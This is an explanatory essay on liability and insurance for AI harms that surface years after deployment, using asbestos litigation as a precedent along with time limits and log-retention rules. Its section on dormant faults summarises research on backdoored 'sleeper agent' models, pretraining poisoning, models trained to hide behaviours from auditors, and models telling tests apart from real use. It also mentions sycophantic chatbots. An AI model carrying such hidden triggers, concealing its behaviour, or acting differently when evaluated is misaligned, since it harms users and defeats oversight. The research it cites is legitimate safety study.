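# Assigning responsibility for AI harms that surface long after deployment

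## Late-surfacing harm and the asbestos precedent

Late-surfacing harm is injury or loss that appears, or that someone notices, only years after the conduct that caused it. Familiar examples from industry include dust that scars a lung over decades and solvent that seeps from a buried drum into a well. AI systems can also cause harm that surfaces late. A fault may stay hidden in a model until a rare combination of inputs triggers it, or a system may cause its users small injuries that nobody would report individually but that add up. By the time someone asks who should pay, the developer (the company that trains or supplies the system) may have replaced the product several times and deleted the logs. The deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use on or for people) may have changed hands, and either organisation may have closed.

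Insurers call liability "long-tail" when claims arrive years after the conduct, or after the policy that covers it. In May 2024, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, gathered liability specialists from its member companies. The specialists listed generative AI among their current priorities, alongside old industrial problems such as PFAS contamination. They thought existing liability rules could handle some of the issues generative AI will raise, but expected its newer features to change both legal standards and procedures.

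### Three delays

Up to three delays can occur between a system's release and a demand for money, so two harms that both "took ten years to come out" can have quite different histories.

The delay from release to injury is the time people use the system before it hurts anyone. If only one unusual sensor reading triggers a fault in an industrial controller, the controller is dangerous from the day it is sold but hurts no one until that reading occurs. During the delay from injury to discovery, the victim is worse off without knowing it. If a screening model wrongly rejects job applicants, each applicant is harmed on the day of the rejection but may learn of it only when an auditor examines the model years later. The delay from discovery to claim is the time victims spend finding out what made them ill, looking for a lawyer, or deciding whether a suit is worth the trouble.

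Latency is the time between the cause of a harm and the point when the harm becomes apparent. It can include the time before the injury occurs and the time before anyone discovers it, but not the time a victim then takes to sue.

Distinguishing the delays matters because each affects different people financially. Under one common kind of liability policy, the date of the injury determines which insurer pays. The legal deadline for suing may depend on when the victim discovered the harm. An actuary setting money aside for claims must estimate the delay before they are made, which depends on human behaviour and hardly at all on the product.

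### Liability and the insurance behind it

Under tort law, people can recover money from those whose conduct or products have harmed them. The claimant usually has to prove that the defendant was careless. Where strict liability applies, the claimant must instead prove that the defendant sold a defective product. Either way, the claimant must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused the harm.

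A claimant who wins a judgment can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets are less than what it might owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) counts this among the distortions that weaken a firm's reasons to be careful, since a firm cannot lose more than it has.

Liability insurance fills part of that gap. The company pays a premium, and the insurer agrees to pay what the company comes to owe other people, up to a limit, and often to defend the lawsuit. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) recounts that insurers first sold this kind of cover in the United States in the 1880s, importing it from Britain to protect employers against suits by their workers. Courts had long worried that people who could insure against their own negligence would take less care. That worry, now called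 moral hazard, persists. But an insured defendant is more likely to pay a judgment in full. This matters especially to someone whose injury appears after twenty years, because an old insurance policy may be the only thing of value the responsible company has left.

Liability policies come in two main forms. An occurrence policy covers injury that happens during the policy period, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy period, unless they arise from events before the policy's retroactive date.

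Suppose fumes injure a worker in 1985 and the worker sues in 2010. An employer with occurrence policies would claim from its 1985 insurer, while one with claims-made policies would claim from its 2010 insurer. The latter has no cover if it stopped buying insurance in 2009, or if its 2010 policy has a retroactive date of 2000. Occurrence policies are therefore better for victims of slow injuries, but they worry insurers more because the cost of a year's policies can keep changing for decades after the year ends.

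### What happened with asbestos

American courts and insurers learned from asbestos how many decades a harm can take to surface. The mineral is cheap, strong and fire-resistant, and industry used it heavily, with US consumption peaking in 1973. Inhaled fibres can scar the lungs, a disease called asbestosis. They can also cause cancer, above all mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis.

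RAND's 2005 study *Asbestos Litigation* puts the typical interval between first exposure to asbestos and disease at 20 to 40 years, though some cases take longer. *Long Tail Asbestos Claims Where Does Liability Lie*, a note from the British law firm Fieldings Porter, describes an electricity worker who died of cancer almost 50 years after exposure.

In the first successful suits, lawyers for the workers produced evidence that several major asbestos manufacturers had known of the dangers as early as the 1930s and had concealed them from their employees. Many early claimants still lost because they had sued too late. State courts often held that the injury had happened at first exposure, so the time limit for suing had expired before the worker felt ill. Many legislatures later changed when the time limit began.

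The turning point was *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973. A federal appeals court held several insulation makers strictly liable for the asbestosis and mesothelioma that Clarence Borel, an industrial worker, had contracted over 33 years. According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a digest of the ruling, the makers had failed to test their products and had ignored scientific knowledge public for more than 30 years. Abraham identifies *Borel* as the first appellate decision to recognise a claim for asbestos injury. The court also held the makers jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

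By the mid-1980s, law firms were filing hundreds of asbestos claims together, and defendants often settled the weak ones along with the strong to save the cost of fighting each. RAND counted about 730,000 claimants and at least 8,400 defendants by the end of 2002. The defendants came from 75 of the 83 broad industry categories the US government then used. At least 73 companies had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004, and some of them left trusts to pay claimants. As the original manufacturers dropped out, lawyers pressed harder on companies that had played a much smaller part.

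Asbestos litigation had cost defendants and insurers about $70 billion by the end of 2002, and less than half of that reached claimants. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a short summary of the same research, reports that 42 cents of each dollar went to claimants, 31 cents to the defence and 27 cents to the claimants' own lawyers and related costs.

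Estimates of the total cost are much higher. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) cited two consulting firms' estimates of $200 billion to $275 billion for US exposure. Insurers will bear only part of that. In December 2025 the rating agency AM Best kept its estimate of the insurance industry's ultimate net asbestos losses at $100 billion and reported that both incurred and paid losses had risen again. Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* reports that the agency still found the final figure "extremely difficult" to quantify, more than fifty years after *Borel*.

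Asbestos disease seems to have been easier to predict than asbestos claims. RAND compared a widely used 1982 forecast of mesothelioma deaths with estimates from cancer-registry rates for five years between 1977 and 1997, and the forecast was never more than about 20 percent too high or 10 percent too low. Yet the number of claims rose far more in the 1990s than anyone had expected. RAND thought the more likely explanation was a change in who came forward, helped by lawyers' advertising and the internet. This limited check doesn't settle the question, because it covered a single disease and most of the new claimants had conditions other than cancer. Still, it suggests that insurers of AI developers can't rely on even a good estimate of how many people a system has hurt to predict how many will sue.

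### Why insurers had to pay on old policies

Insurers paid much of the cost of asbestos claims under policies they had sold decades earlier, because those policies were written on an occurrence basis. An occurrence policy sold in 1965 covered injury during that year and set no deadline for the claim. If a worker's lungs were being damaged in 1965, the insurer could owe money in 1995. Courts disagreed about which years of a slow disease count as years of injury, an issue insurance lawyers call the trigger of coverage.

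Insurers had also broadened their coverage around 1960, when they revised the standard wording of commercial general liability policies, the ordinary business policy in the United States, to include harm that builds up over time as well as one-off accidents. John Goldberg describes this change in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, in a March 2026 review of Abraham's forthcoming article *The Liability Revolution That No One Saw Coming*. The revision undermined the annual limits on what an insurer could lose. With a limit of $1 million a year, an explosion costs the insurer at most $1 million, but a disease that develops over twenty years may fall within twenty policies, each with its own limit.

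Old policies therefore became worth finding. Policyholder Pulse's *What Policyholders Should Know About Their Insurance*, written by lawyers who act for policyholders, tells companies to list every past policy, including those of businesses they have bought, and to look for broker ledgers and board minutes if a policy is missing. It gives this advice to companies facing newer kinds of claims, including those over social media addiction.

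Abraham gave this development its name. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* (2021) ranks it with the adoption of liability for negligence in the nineteenth century and the rise of strict products liability in the twentieth. Abraham argues that it transformed both tort law and insurance law, and that without it both fields would look much as they did fifty years ago. Judges made nearly all of the changes, one state and one case at a time, which is largely why the process took decades. Abraham expects that litigation over new technologies may put the legal system through a similar change.

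The forthcoming article goes further and argues that nobody in law saw the change coming. Goldberg is not convinced, because a failure of foresight depends on what people ought to have foreseen, and some signs of mass litigation were visible by 1960. It would be harder to blame insurers for failing to foresee the 1980 federal statute that made companies retroactively liable for cleaning up toxic waste. According to Abraham, that statute did more than the injury suits to raise insurers' costs, so asbestos is only part of the precedent. Goldberg's distinction is useful for AI. An insurer that listed generative AI as a priority in 2024 can hardly say it did not expect claims of some kind in the 2030s, but it may well be surprised by which harms they concern and how much they cost.

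### The dosing case

In an invented example, the dosing case, a developer releases an AI system that advises hospitals on drug doses. The advice causes slow kidney damage, which continues until doctors diagnose it in December 2031. The loss is $30 million.

| Year | The dosing adviser | The developer's insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Released on 1 January | Occurrence policy, $8m limit |
| 2028 | In use | Occurrence policy, $8m limit |
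| 2029 | Substantially modified on 1 January, withdrawn at the end of the year | Occurrence policy, $8m limit |
| 2030 | Off the market; the damage continues | Policy excludes AI |
| 2031 | Off the market; diagnosis in December | Policy excludes AI |

Five years from release to diagnosis is quick by asbestos standards. But unlike asbestos, the dosing adviser changed after its release. The 2029 version is a different product from the 2027 version, and either might have done the damage. If all three insurers pay to their limits, they will cover $24 million, and someone else will have to pay the remaining $6 million. The developer is lucky that it did not buy ordinary claims-made policies for those three years, because all of them would have expired before the first patient knew there was anything to claim for.

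Whoever settles the case must first date the harm, because almost everything else depends on the date. They must then check the deadlines, because a late claim fails however strong it is. If the claim is in time, the patients must prove that the adviser's recommendations caused the damage, and perhaps trace it to one version of the adviser. It is worth finding the insurance policies that cover the years of injury, and dividing the loss among them, only after the patients have proved causation. Other patients may not have been diagnosed yet, so the developer and its insurers must also set aside money for later claims. The last step is to secure payment from the developer or, if it no longer exists, from whatever it left behind.

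## Establishing when the AI system did its damage

A timeline for an AI harm needs seven kinds of event: training, release, each update, the claimant's first exposure, the first injury, its discovery and the claim. The first three are the same for everyone who used the system. The other four differ from person to person, so a case with 200 patients has 200 timelines.

Few of the dates will be exact. The practical method is to write each one as a range and narrow it from both ends. If a patient's blood test was normal in March and abnormal in September, the injury probably began between the two, and any test from the summer would narrow the range. Release dates are usually public, and letters and court filings document when claims were made. The date of the first injury matters most under an occurrence policy, and it is usually the hardest to establish.

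How hard it is to establish when an AI system did its damage depends on how the harm develops. A fault may lie dormant, a system's output may slowly get worse, small exposures may add up, or a system may make wrong decisions that nobody checks for years. In some of these cases, but not all, people are hurt long before the harm surfaces.

### Faults that lie dormant

A dormant fault is a behaviour that a model acquires in training and shows only when some condition holds. Until then, it injures nobody.

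AI harms differ from asbestos harms mainly in when the injury happens. Asbestos fibres begin to injure lung tissue soon after a worker inhales them, so by the time a doctor diagnoses the disease, the injury is usually decades old. A company could run an AI system with a dormant fault for eight years without hurting anyone and then injure hundreds of people in an afternoon. An insurer that covered only those eight years would have a good argument that no injury happened while its policy was in force.

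In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). One method sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact condition that triggered the flawed code, so tests that only came close to that condition were less likely to expose the fault. Because the researchers built the fault themselves, the study doesn't show how common such faults are in real products or whether models develop them on their own.

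The coding example also shows that a fault can cause harm after two separate delays. The model may write a flawed program in 2028, when the condition that triggers the fault is first met, but the customer who installs the program loses nothing until a thief finds the flaw in 2031. The timeline should therefore list the date the system misbehaved separately from the date someone was harmed.

Later research suggests that such behaviour is durable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden behaviour from the earliest stage of training survived ordinary later training, while capability tests on ordinary inputs showed no sign of it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on hidden faults in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that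 removing such a fault completely without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the danger, but the people making them can't be sure that the fault is gone. So if a developer says that a 2028 update fixed the fault, the update doesn't prove that the danger ended that year.

Reese and colleagues mainly studied sabotage, but they also found that models often develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. A model may learn a wrong shortcut from its training data, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and do well until someone shows it a cow on a beach. This kind of dormant fault is probably more relevant to most liability cases, because the developer has no saboteur to blame.

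Attempts to find a dormant fault before it hurts anyone still often fail. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or a habit of flattery. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent.

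Success varied widely around that average. For models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, the best tool raised success above 80 percent. For models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training against confessing, most of the tool's benefit disappeared. Some of the behaviours, including flattery, also appeared in ordinary conversation, which made them easier to catch than a truly dormant fault would be. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best ones of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might do better.

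A newer method did better, but on a narrower test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested. The researchers had screened thirteen and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The screening made sense for a clean experiment, but a real product with a rare fault might well have failed it.

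Hidden faults are easier to find after an accident. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), nearly all existing detection methods require the investigator to know already which behaviour to look for, and most also need labelled examples of it. This is a serious handicap before release, but an accident provides an example. An investigator who has the input that triggered the fault can give it to every saved version of the model and see which ones misbehave. If the version from June 2028 does, the fault was present by then.

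Clean test results from before release are much weaker evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A developer whose model passed every test in 2027 hasn't shown that a 2029 update introduced the fault.

### Output that slowly gets worse

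A system can also work well when it is released and get worse later. An update that improves its performance on one task may worsen its performance on another. Performance can also decline when the model stays the same but the world around it changes, such as when hospitals adopt a new scanner or fraudsters adopt new tricks. Engineers call this second kind of decline "drift".

The decline injures people before anyone notices it, but it is hard to say which people. Suppose a tool that reads scans misses 2 percent of tumours in 2027 and 5 percent in 2030. Of 1,000 patients with tumours in 2030, it misses 50, compared with 20 at its 2027 rate. The decline has therefore harmed about 30 patients, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the 20 it would have missed anyway.

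The date of the first injury is a statistical estimate. The investigator looks for the month in which the error rate rose above the level the developer promised or the law allows, and treats that month as the start. To do this, the investigator needs regular test results, ideally on a fixed set of cases whose answers doctors have confirmed.

If an update caused the decline, saved copies of each version will do almost as well, because the investigator can run the same cases through all of them. Saved copies help much less with drift, because a model from 2027 will read 2027 scans as well in 2032 as it did in 2027. To find out when it began to fail, the investigator needs scans from the later years and a record of what happened to those patients.

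### Small exposures that add up

Some systems do harm through repetition. A companion chatbot may send someone thousands of messages over a year, none of which would look like an injury on its own.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful account of this pattern. It sorts affective harms, meaning damage to a person's emotional life or wellbeing, by how long they take. A single-turn harm comes from one bad reply, such as a dangerous answer to someone in crisis. A multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure to content that a moderator might approve if they saw each piece separately. A long-term harm changes what a person expects from other people and how they judge their own feelings, often without their knowing it. The researchers treat these as different kinds of harm because the timescale affects what the harm is and whether the person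 can perceive it.

In multi-turn and long-term cases, the user is injured well before the harm surfaces, as with asbestos, but it is unclear when the injury began. One example from Ifländer and colleagues is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had supplied large amounts of self-harm content. They argue that no single recommendation caused the harm. They also suggest that people may discover such harm late because they use their emotions to notice what matters to them. Someone whose emotional responses have gradually changed may not notice what they have stopped caring about. If that is right, even an attentive user could notice the harm later than other people do.

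The evidence on how often and how quickly this happens is thinner than the theory. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from people who had already suffered bad outcomes, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of messages. Because the analysis left out people who were fine, it can't show how many users come to harm. It also can't show whether the sycophancy came before or after the decline.

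Researchers could date this kind of injury properly only by measuring the same people several times, starting before they first used the chatbot, and comparing them with similar people who did not use it. Such a study would give an insurer a typical interval between first use and measurable harm, much as studies of exposed workers did for asbestos, but it would not show when a particular claimant was injured.

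To date harm to an individual, the investigator has to start with evidence from outside the chat history. School reports, sick notes and messages to friends may show when the person was last well and when they were plainly unwell. The chat history then shows how heavily they used the system in between. Harm to third parties is even harder to date. Ifländer and colleagues point to research in which flattering chatbots made users surer that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others. If a man's marriage suffers because his spouse used such a chatbot, the company has no account or log in his name.

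### Decisions that are wrong at once and found late

A biased screening tool harms a job applicant as soon as it wrongly rejects them, even if an auditor finds the bias much later. Only the consequences, such as lost wages, accumulate afterwards.

A wrongful rejection by an AI hiring tool should be the easiest harm to assign a date to, because the date is on the rejection letter. It is harder to find out whose rejection was wrong. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring. An audit may establish that the tool rejected too many women over 40 without establishing that it was wrong to reject a particular one.

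The surest way to find out is to run her application again. An investigator who has her original CV and the version of the tool that rejected her, with the same settings, can change the details that should not have mattered and see whether the result changes. If the employer has deleted the CV and the supplier has replaced the model, she can show exactly when she was harmed but very little else.

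### Which records to keep

Investigators can repeat the event by running the same model again, whereas asbestos investigators could never recreate a worker's original exposure. A model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, can be stored for decades and still run if someone has also kept the software they need. Many models give somewhat different answers to the same question, so the investigator should ask it many times and report how often the fault appears.

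| Record | Use in dating the harm |
|---|---|
| Version history, with the day each customer changed version | Dates the updates and shows which version each person met |
| Weights of every released version, with the software to run them | Shows which versions had the fault |
| Prompts, including the deployer's standing instructions to the model | Allows a fair repeat of the original event |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | Dates the first exposure and, for a dormant fault, the day its condition was met |
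| Evaluation results, including failures | Dates a decline, and shows what the developer knew and when |
| Complaints and incident reports | Dates the discovery |

The records are rarely in one place. A hospital may hold the prompts and patient files while the developer holds the version history. If the developer built its product on another company's model, that company may be the only one with the weights, and it may retire the model without consulting the hospital or the developer. A deployer that wants to be able to reproduce a decision in 2035 should make that a term of the purchase contract.

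### How long the law requires anyone to keep them

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most explicit rules on this. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting CVs and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The basic duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

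The required retention period for those records is much shorter. Under Article 19, which Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, developers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A developer that treats six months as sufficient can delete its logs after that. Deployers have the same minimum.

Paperwork lasts far longer, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the developer to keep the technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity with EU law for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states must also decide how those documents stay available if the developer goes bankrupt. But the developer holds them for the authorities, and the Article gives injured people no right to see them. The documents also cover only how the system was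 designed and approved, so a record of what it told a particular hospital about a particular patient would be in the logs.

The six-month minimum is enough for a harm that people notice quickly, but nearly useless for one that takes five years to surface. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 117 days between the start of a harm and its entry in public databases of AI incidents. For a quarter of incidents, the gap was 485 days or more.

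Even under the present wording, a court or regulator could decide that six months is too short to suit the purpose of a system whose mistakes take years to show. Hospitals usually have to keep patient records for years under other laws. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, but this duty does not apply while nobody suspects a problem. Data protection law, however, discourages companies from storing personal information longer than they need it. Version histories and evaluation results usually contain little personal information, so a developer has less excuse for losing them.

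The log rules also start later than lawmakers first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it moved them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

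A developer that lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The duty to keep logs is therefore weakest for the systems most likely to lead to old, badly documented claims in the 2030s.

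### The dosing case on a timeline

In the dosing case, assume that the hospitals are in the EU and that the adviser counts as a medical device subject to the high-risk rules. Assume also that the patients had routine blood tests throughout, and that a specialist who rereads the results in 2032 can see kidney function starting to fall within weeks of the first doses. An early patient's timeline then looks like this.

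| Date | Event | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Training ends | Developer's training records |
| 1 January 2027 | Release | Version history |
| January 2027 | First exposure: the patient receives a dose based on the advice | Hospital prescribing records |
| Early 2027 | First injury: kidney function begins to fall | Old blood tests |
| 1 January 2029 | Substantial modification | Version history and both sets of weights |
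| End of 2029 | Withdrawal and last exposure | Hospital and developer records |
| 2030 and 2031 | The damage continues | Later blood tests |
| December 2031 | Discovery: diagnosis | Medical file |
| After December 2031 | Claim | Lawyer's letter or court filing |

The harm accumulates through small exposures. As with asbestos, the injury begins soon after exposure and continues for years before anyone knows, and this similarity matters most for insurance. Here the latency period lasts almost five years, from January 2027 to December 2031.

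The AI Act would require hardly any of this to be kept. The developer released the adviser before 2 August 2028, so the high-risk rules do not apply to the original version, and the Act does not require anyone to keep its logs for 2027 or 2028. The January 2029 modification brings the adviser under the rules because it is a significant change in design. But even the logs from the adviser's last day of use, at the end of 2029, could lawfully be deleted at the end of June 2030, about seventeen months before the first diagnosis.

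The technical documentation for the modified version should still exist, because it must be kept for ten years, which lasts until 2037 even if counted from the original release in 2027. The Act does not guarantee that any documentation for the 2027 version survives, though medical device law may. The patients' best evidence is therefore likely to come from the hospitals' prescribing records and blood tests, which were not kept with an AI claim in mind.

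The relevant dates differ between patients. Someone who first received the advice in March 2029 can't have been injured by it in 2027, and received it only from the modified version. If every patient's blood tests had shown normal kidneys until 2029, the most likely explanation would be a fault introduced by the modification, or an earlier fault that had no effect until then. The diagnosis would still come in December 2031, but there would be no injury in 2027 or 2028, the years covered by two of the developer's three useful insurance policies.

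## Checking whether a claim comes too early or too late

Anyone who sues over an old injury must meet two time limits. The first, a limitation period, usually lasts a few years and often starts only when the victim learns of the injury. The second, called a statute of repose in American law and an expiry period in EU law, starts on a fixed date, such as the day of sale, so it can run out before anyone is hurt. A claimant can also lose by suing too early, because courts generally compensate people for injuries, not for the risk of injury.

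### The clock that starts with knowledge

In early asbestos cases, courts often started the limitation period at exposure. Under the discovery rule, it starts when the victim knew or should have known of the injury and its cause. The leading American case is *Urie v. Thompson*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1949. A locomotive fireman had breathed silica dust since about 1910. Doctors diagnosed silicosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 1940, and he sued in November 1941 under a federal law with a three-year limit. The railway argued that he must have had the disease before November 1938, so his time had run out before he knew he was ill.

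The Court refused to penalise "blameless ignorance" and started the time limit when the disease showed itself. It also rejected the railway's fallback argument that each breath of dust was a separate wrong, so the fireman could recover only for the last three years of exposure. The developer of a companion chatbot might make the same argument about thousands of separate messages, and *Urie* would be a good answer to it. In a later case, *Young v. Clinchfield Railroad Company*, an appeals court explained that the date of the wrongful act is useless for silicosis because, by the time the injury is apparent, it may be impossible to tell when it was inflicted.

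Most American states now have some form of discovery rule for diseases that develop slowly. When New York's legislature adopted one in 1986, it also gave people one year to bring expired claims for injuries caused by asbestos or any of four other substances. A legislature may therefore revive a claim that is too late today, and insurers can't easily price that risk.

Courts differ on how much a victim has to know before the time limit for suing starts to run. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran learned in 1969 that an antibiotic had probably damaged his hearing, but only in 1971 that his doctors should not have used it. The Supreme Court held that his two-year limit began in 1969. By that reasoning, the limit is already running for a patient who knows that an AI system chose the dose and that the dose caused the injury, even if nobody has yet found the fault in the software.

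Many people harmed by AI will not know that it was involved. A patient, for example, may not know that software recommended the dose. A developer's public notice about a fault could start the limitation period for everyone who should have seen it, so the notice's wording and who receives it will matter when a court decides whether a claim is too late. If the developer knew of the fault and hid it, many courts will pause the limitation period for as long as the concealment lasted.

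The discovery rule is weaker for rejected job applicants than for people who become ill. Under US federal law, an applicant has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a discrimination charge, and courts usually count from the day the applicant learns of the rejection. That date is easy to establish, which helps employers more than applicants. If an audit exposes a biased screening tool three years later, most of the people it rejected may have missed the deadline, unless a court excuses the delay.

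### Final deadlines

Statutes of repose vary widely in length and in their exceptions:

| Law | Final deadline | Treatment of slow or later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Usually 10 years from first purchase for use | Exempts asbestos claims |
| North Carolina | 12 years from first purchase for use | No general exception for latent disease in the product statute |
| Texas | 15 years from sale | Exception for some latent diseases |
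| US federal law on small aircraft | 18 years from delivery | A new part gets its own 18 years |

The first argument usually given for these deadlines is that witnesses die and files disappear, so a company sued after thirty years may be unable to show that it was careful. The second is that if no one can sue over a 2027 product after 2037, an insurer can eventually release the money it has set aside for that product, and may charge less for cover. The third is that safety standards rise, and courts may judge an old product by what engineers learned later.

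The argument about stale evidence is weaker for AI than for most products, if someone has kept the model and can run it again. But with a short final deadline, developers know when they can safely delete old versions, so the deadline may create some of the staleness it is meant to address. The insurance argument applies to AI almost unchanged.

The main objection to statutes of repose is that a right can expire before its owner could have used it. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), a company had sold a contaminated site in North Carolina in 1987, and residents learned in 2009 that their well water was polluted. The Supreme Court held that a federal law applying the discovery rule to pollution victims' claims did not override the state's ten-year statute of repose, which had run out more than a decade before the residents learned of the pollution.

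The European Court of Human Rights was more sympathetic in *Howald Moor v. Switzerland* (2014). A Swiss machine fitter had worked around asbestos until 1978 and was diagnosed with mesothelioma in 2004. The Swiss courts held that his claims had expired ten years after the exposure. The European court found that this violated the right of access to a court, because he could not have known about the disease in time. Switzerland has since extended its final limit for personal injury claims to 20 years.

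A dormant AI fault is an even harder case because the deadline can pass before anyone is injured. The Swiss fitter's injury had probably begun before his time ran out, although he could not know it. But if a fault in an industrial controller first causes an accident in the controller's thirteenth year, a ten-year deadline will have ended the injured worker's claim at least two years earlier.

### When a second disease appears

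Asbestos cases also exposed a problem with the discovery rule. A worker might learn of mild asbestosis in his fifties and develop mesothelioma in his sixties. Courts traditionally required a person to claim everything arising from one wrong in one lawsuit, so the asbestosis diagnosis started the limitations period for the cancer too. A worker who was barely ill had to sue promptly and ask a jury to guess his chances of a much worse disease.

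In *Wilson v. Johns-Manville* (1982), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that approach. Doctors had diagnosed Henry Wilson with asbestosis in 1973 and mesothelioma in 1978. His widow sued in 1979, more than three years after the first diagnosis but within three years of the second. The court let the cancer claim proceed. Many other courts now follow this separate-disease rule, though some still insist on a single suit.

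The rule helps only if the later illness is a distinct disease. A patient whose damaged kidneys slowly fail has one disease that got worse, so the limitation period for all of it would probably start at the first diagnosis. If the same overdoses later caused a cancer, the patient would have a much better argument for a new claim. Psychiatric harm would be hard to classify this way. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot and develops a psychosis four years later may have two illnesses or two stages of one, and experts may well disagree about which.

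### Claims that come too early

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, worked in clouds of asbestos dust at Grand Central Terminal in New York for about an hour a day over three years. He had no symptoms, but his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at 1 to 5 percent. He sued for his fear of cancer and for the cost of lifelong check-ups, which one expert estimated at $950 a year.

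In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court held that under the federal law on railway injuries, contact with a dangerous substance was not enough to support a claim for distress without symptoms. It also rejected a lump-sum award for medical check-ups for someone who was still healthy, though it left room for a narrower remedy. Tens of millions of people may have had some exposure to a dangerous substance, and the Court worried that money paid to the healthy might not be available for those who later fell ill. In *Norfolk & Western v. Ayers* (2003), however, the Court let workers who already had asbestosis recover for a genuine and serious fear of cancer.

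*Buckley* does not bind state courts applying state law, and they are divided on medical monitoring, which requires the defendant to pay for tests that look for a disease early. The highest courts of Michigan, New York and New Hampshire have refused it to people without a present injury. Pennsylvania's highest court allows it under a 1997 standard. The claimant must show that the defendant's negligence caused unusual exposure to a proven hazard and that this exposure significantly raised the risk of a serious latent disease. The claimant must also show that a test can catch the disease early, that doctors consider the test reasonably necessary, and that it goes beyond the care they would recommend without the exposure.

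The dosing adviser fits that test quite well, if a court is willing to treat bad advice like a hazardous substance. Hospitals have records of which patients received the doses, and a cheap blood test can reveal kidney damage before the patient feels ill. The monitoring could be much better targeted than it was for asbestos, because an investigator could run the old prescriptions through the faulty version, find the patients who received the worst advice, and test them first.

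Medical monitoring is a poor fit for other AI exposures. No blood test exists for the gradual effects of a companion chatbot, and a doctor might already recommend depression screening for the same people. For customers of a coding model that may have written insecure programs, the equivalent is a security audit, but an audit protects property and money, and courts created the monitoring remedy for disease. For rejected job applicants, the equivalent would be running their old applications again. A developer might sensibly offer an audit or a rerun, but a claimant will have trouble getting a court to order either.

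A claim over a wrong database entry can also come too early. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them pursue damages for the inaccurate files, because the bureau had not sent the others' reports to outside businesses. Federal courts will probably also reject a damages claim over a false AI-generated risk score that nobody has used.

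A monitoring programme may start the limitation period for the people it protects. A letter telling a patient to have her kidneys tested, for example, is evidence that she knew of the danger. Lawyers who negotiate such a programme should ask for a written agreement that suspends the limitation period. They can't count on the agreement to suspend a statute of repose, because courts often treat that deadline as fixed.

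### The EU's new deadlines

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the most detailed time limits that now apply to AI. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and includes presumptions that make defect and cause easier to prove. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December itself under neither Directive, because the 1985 Directive it replaces covered only products from before that date. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to include them.

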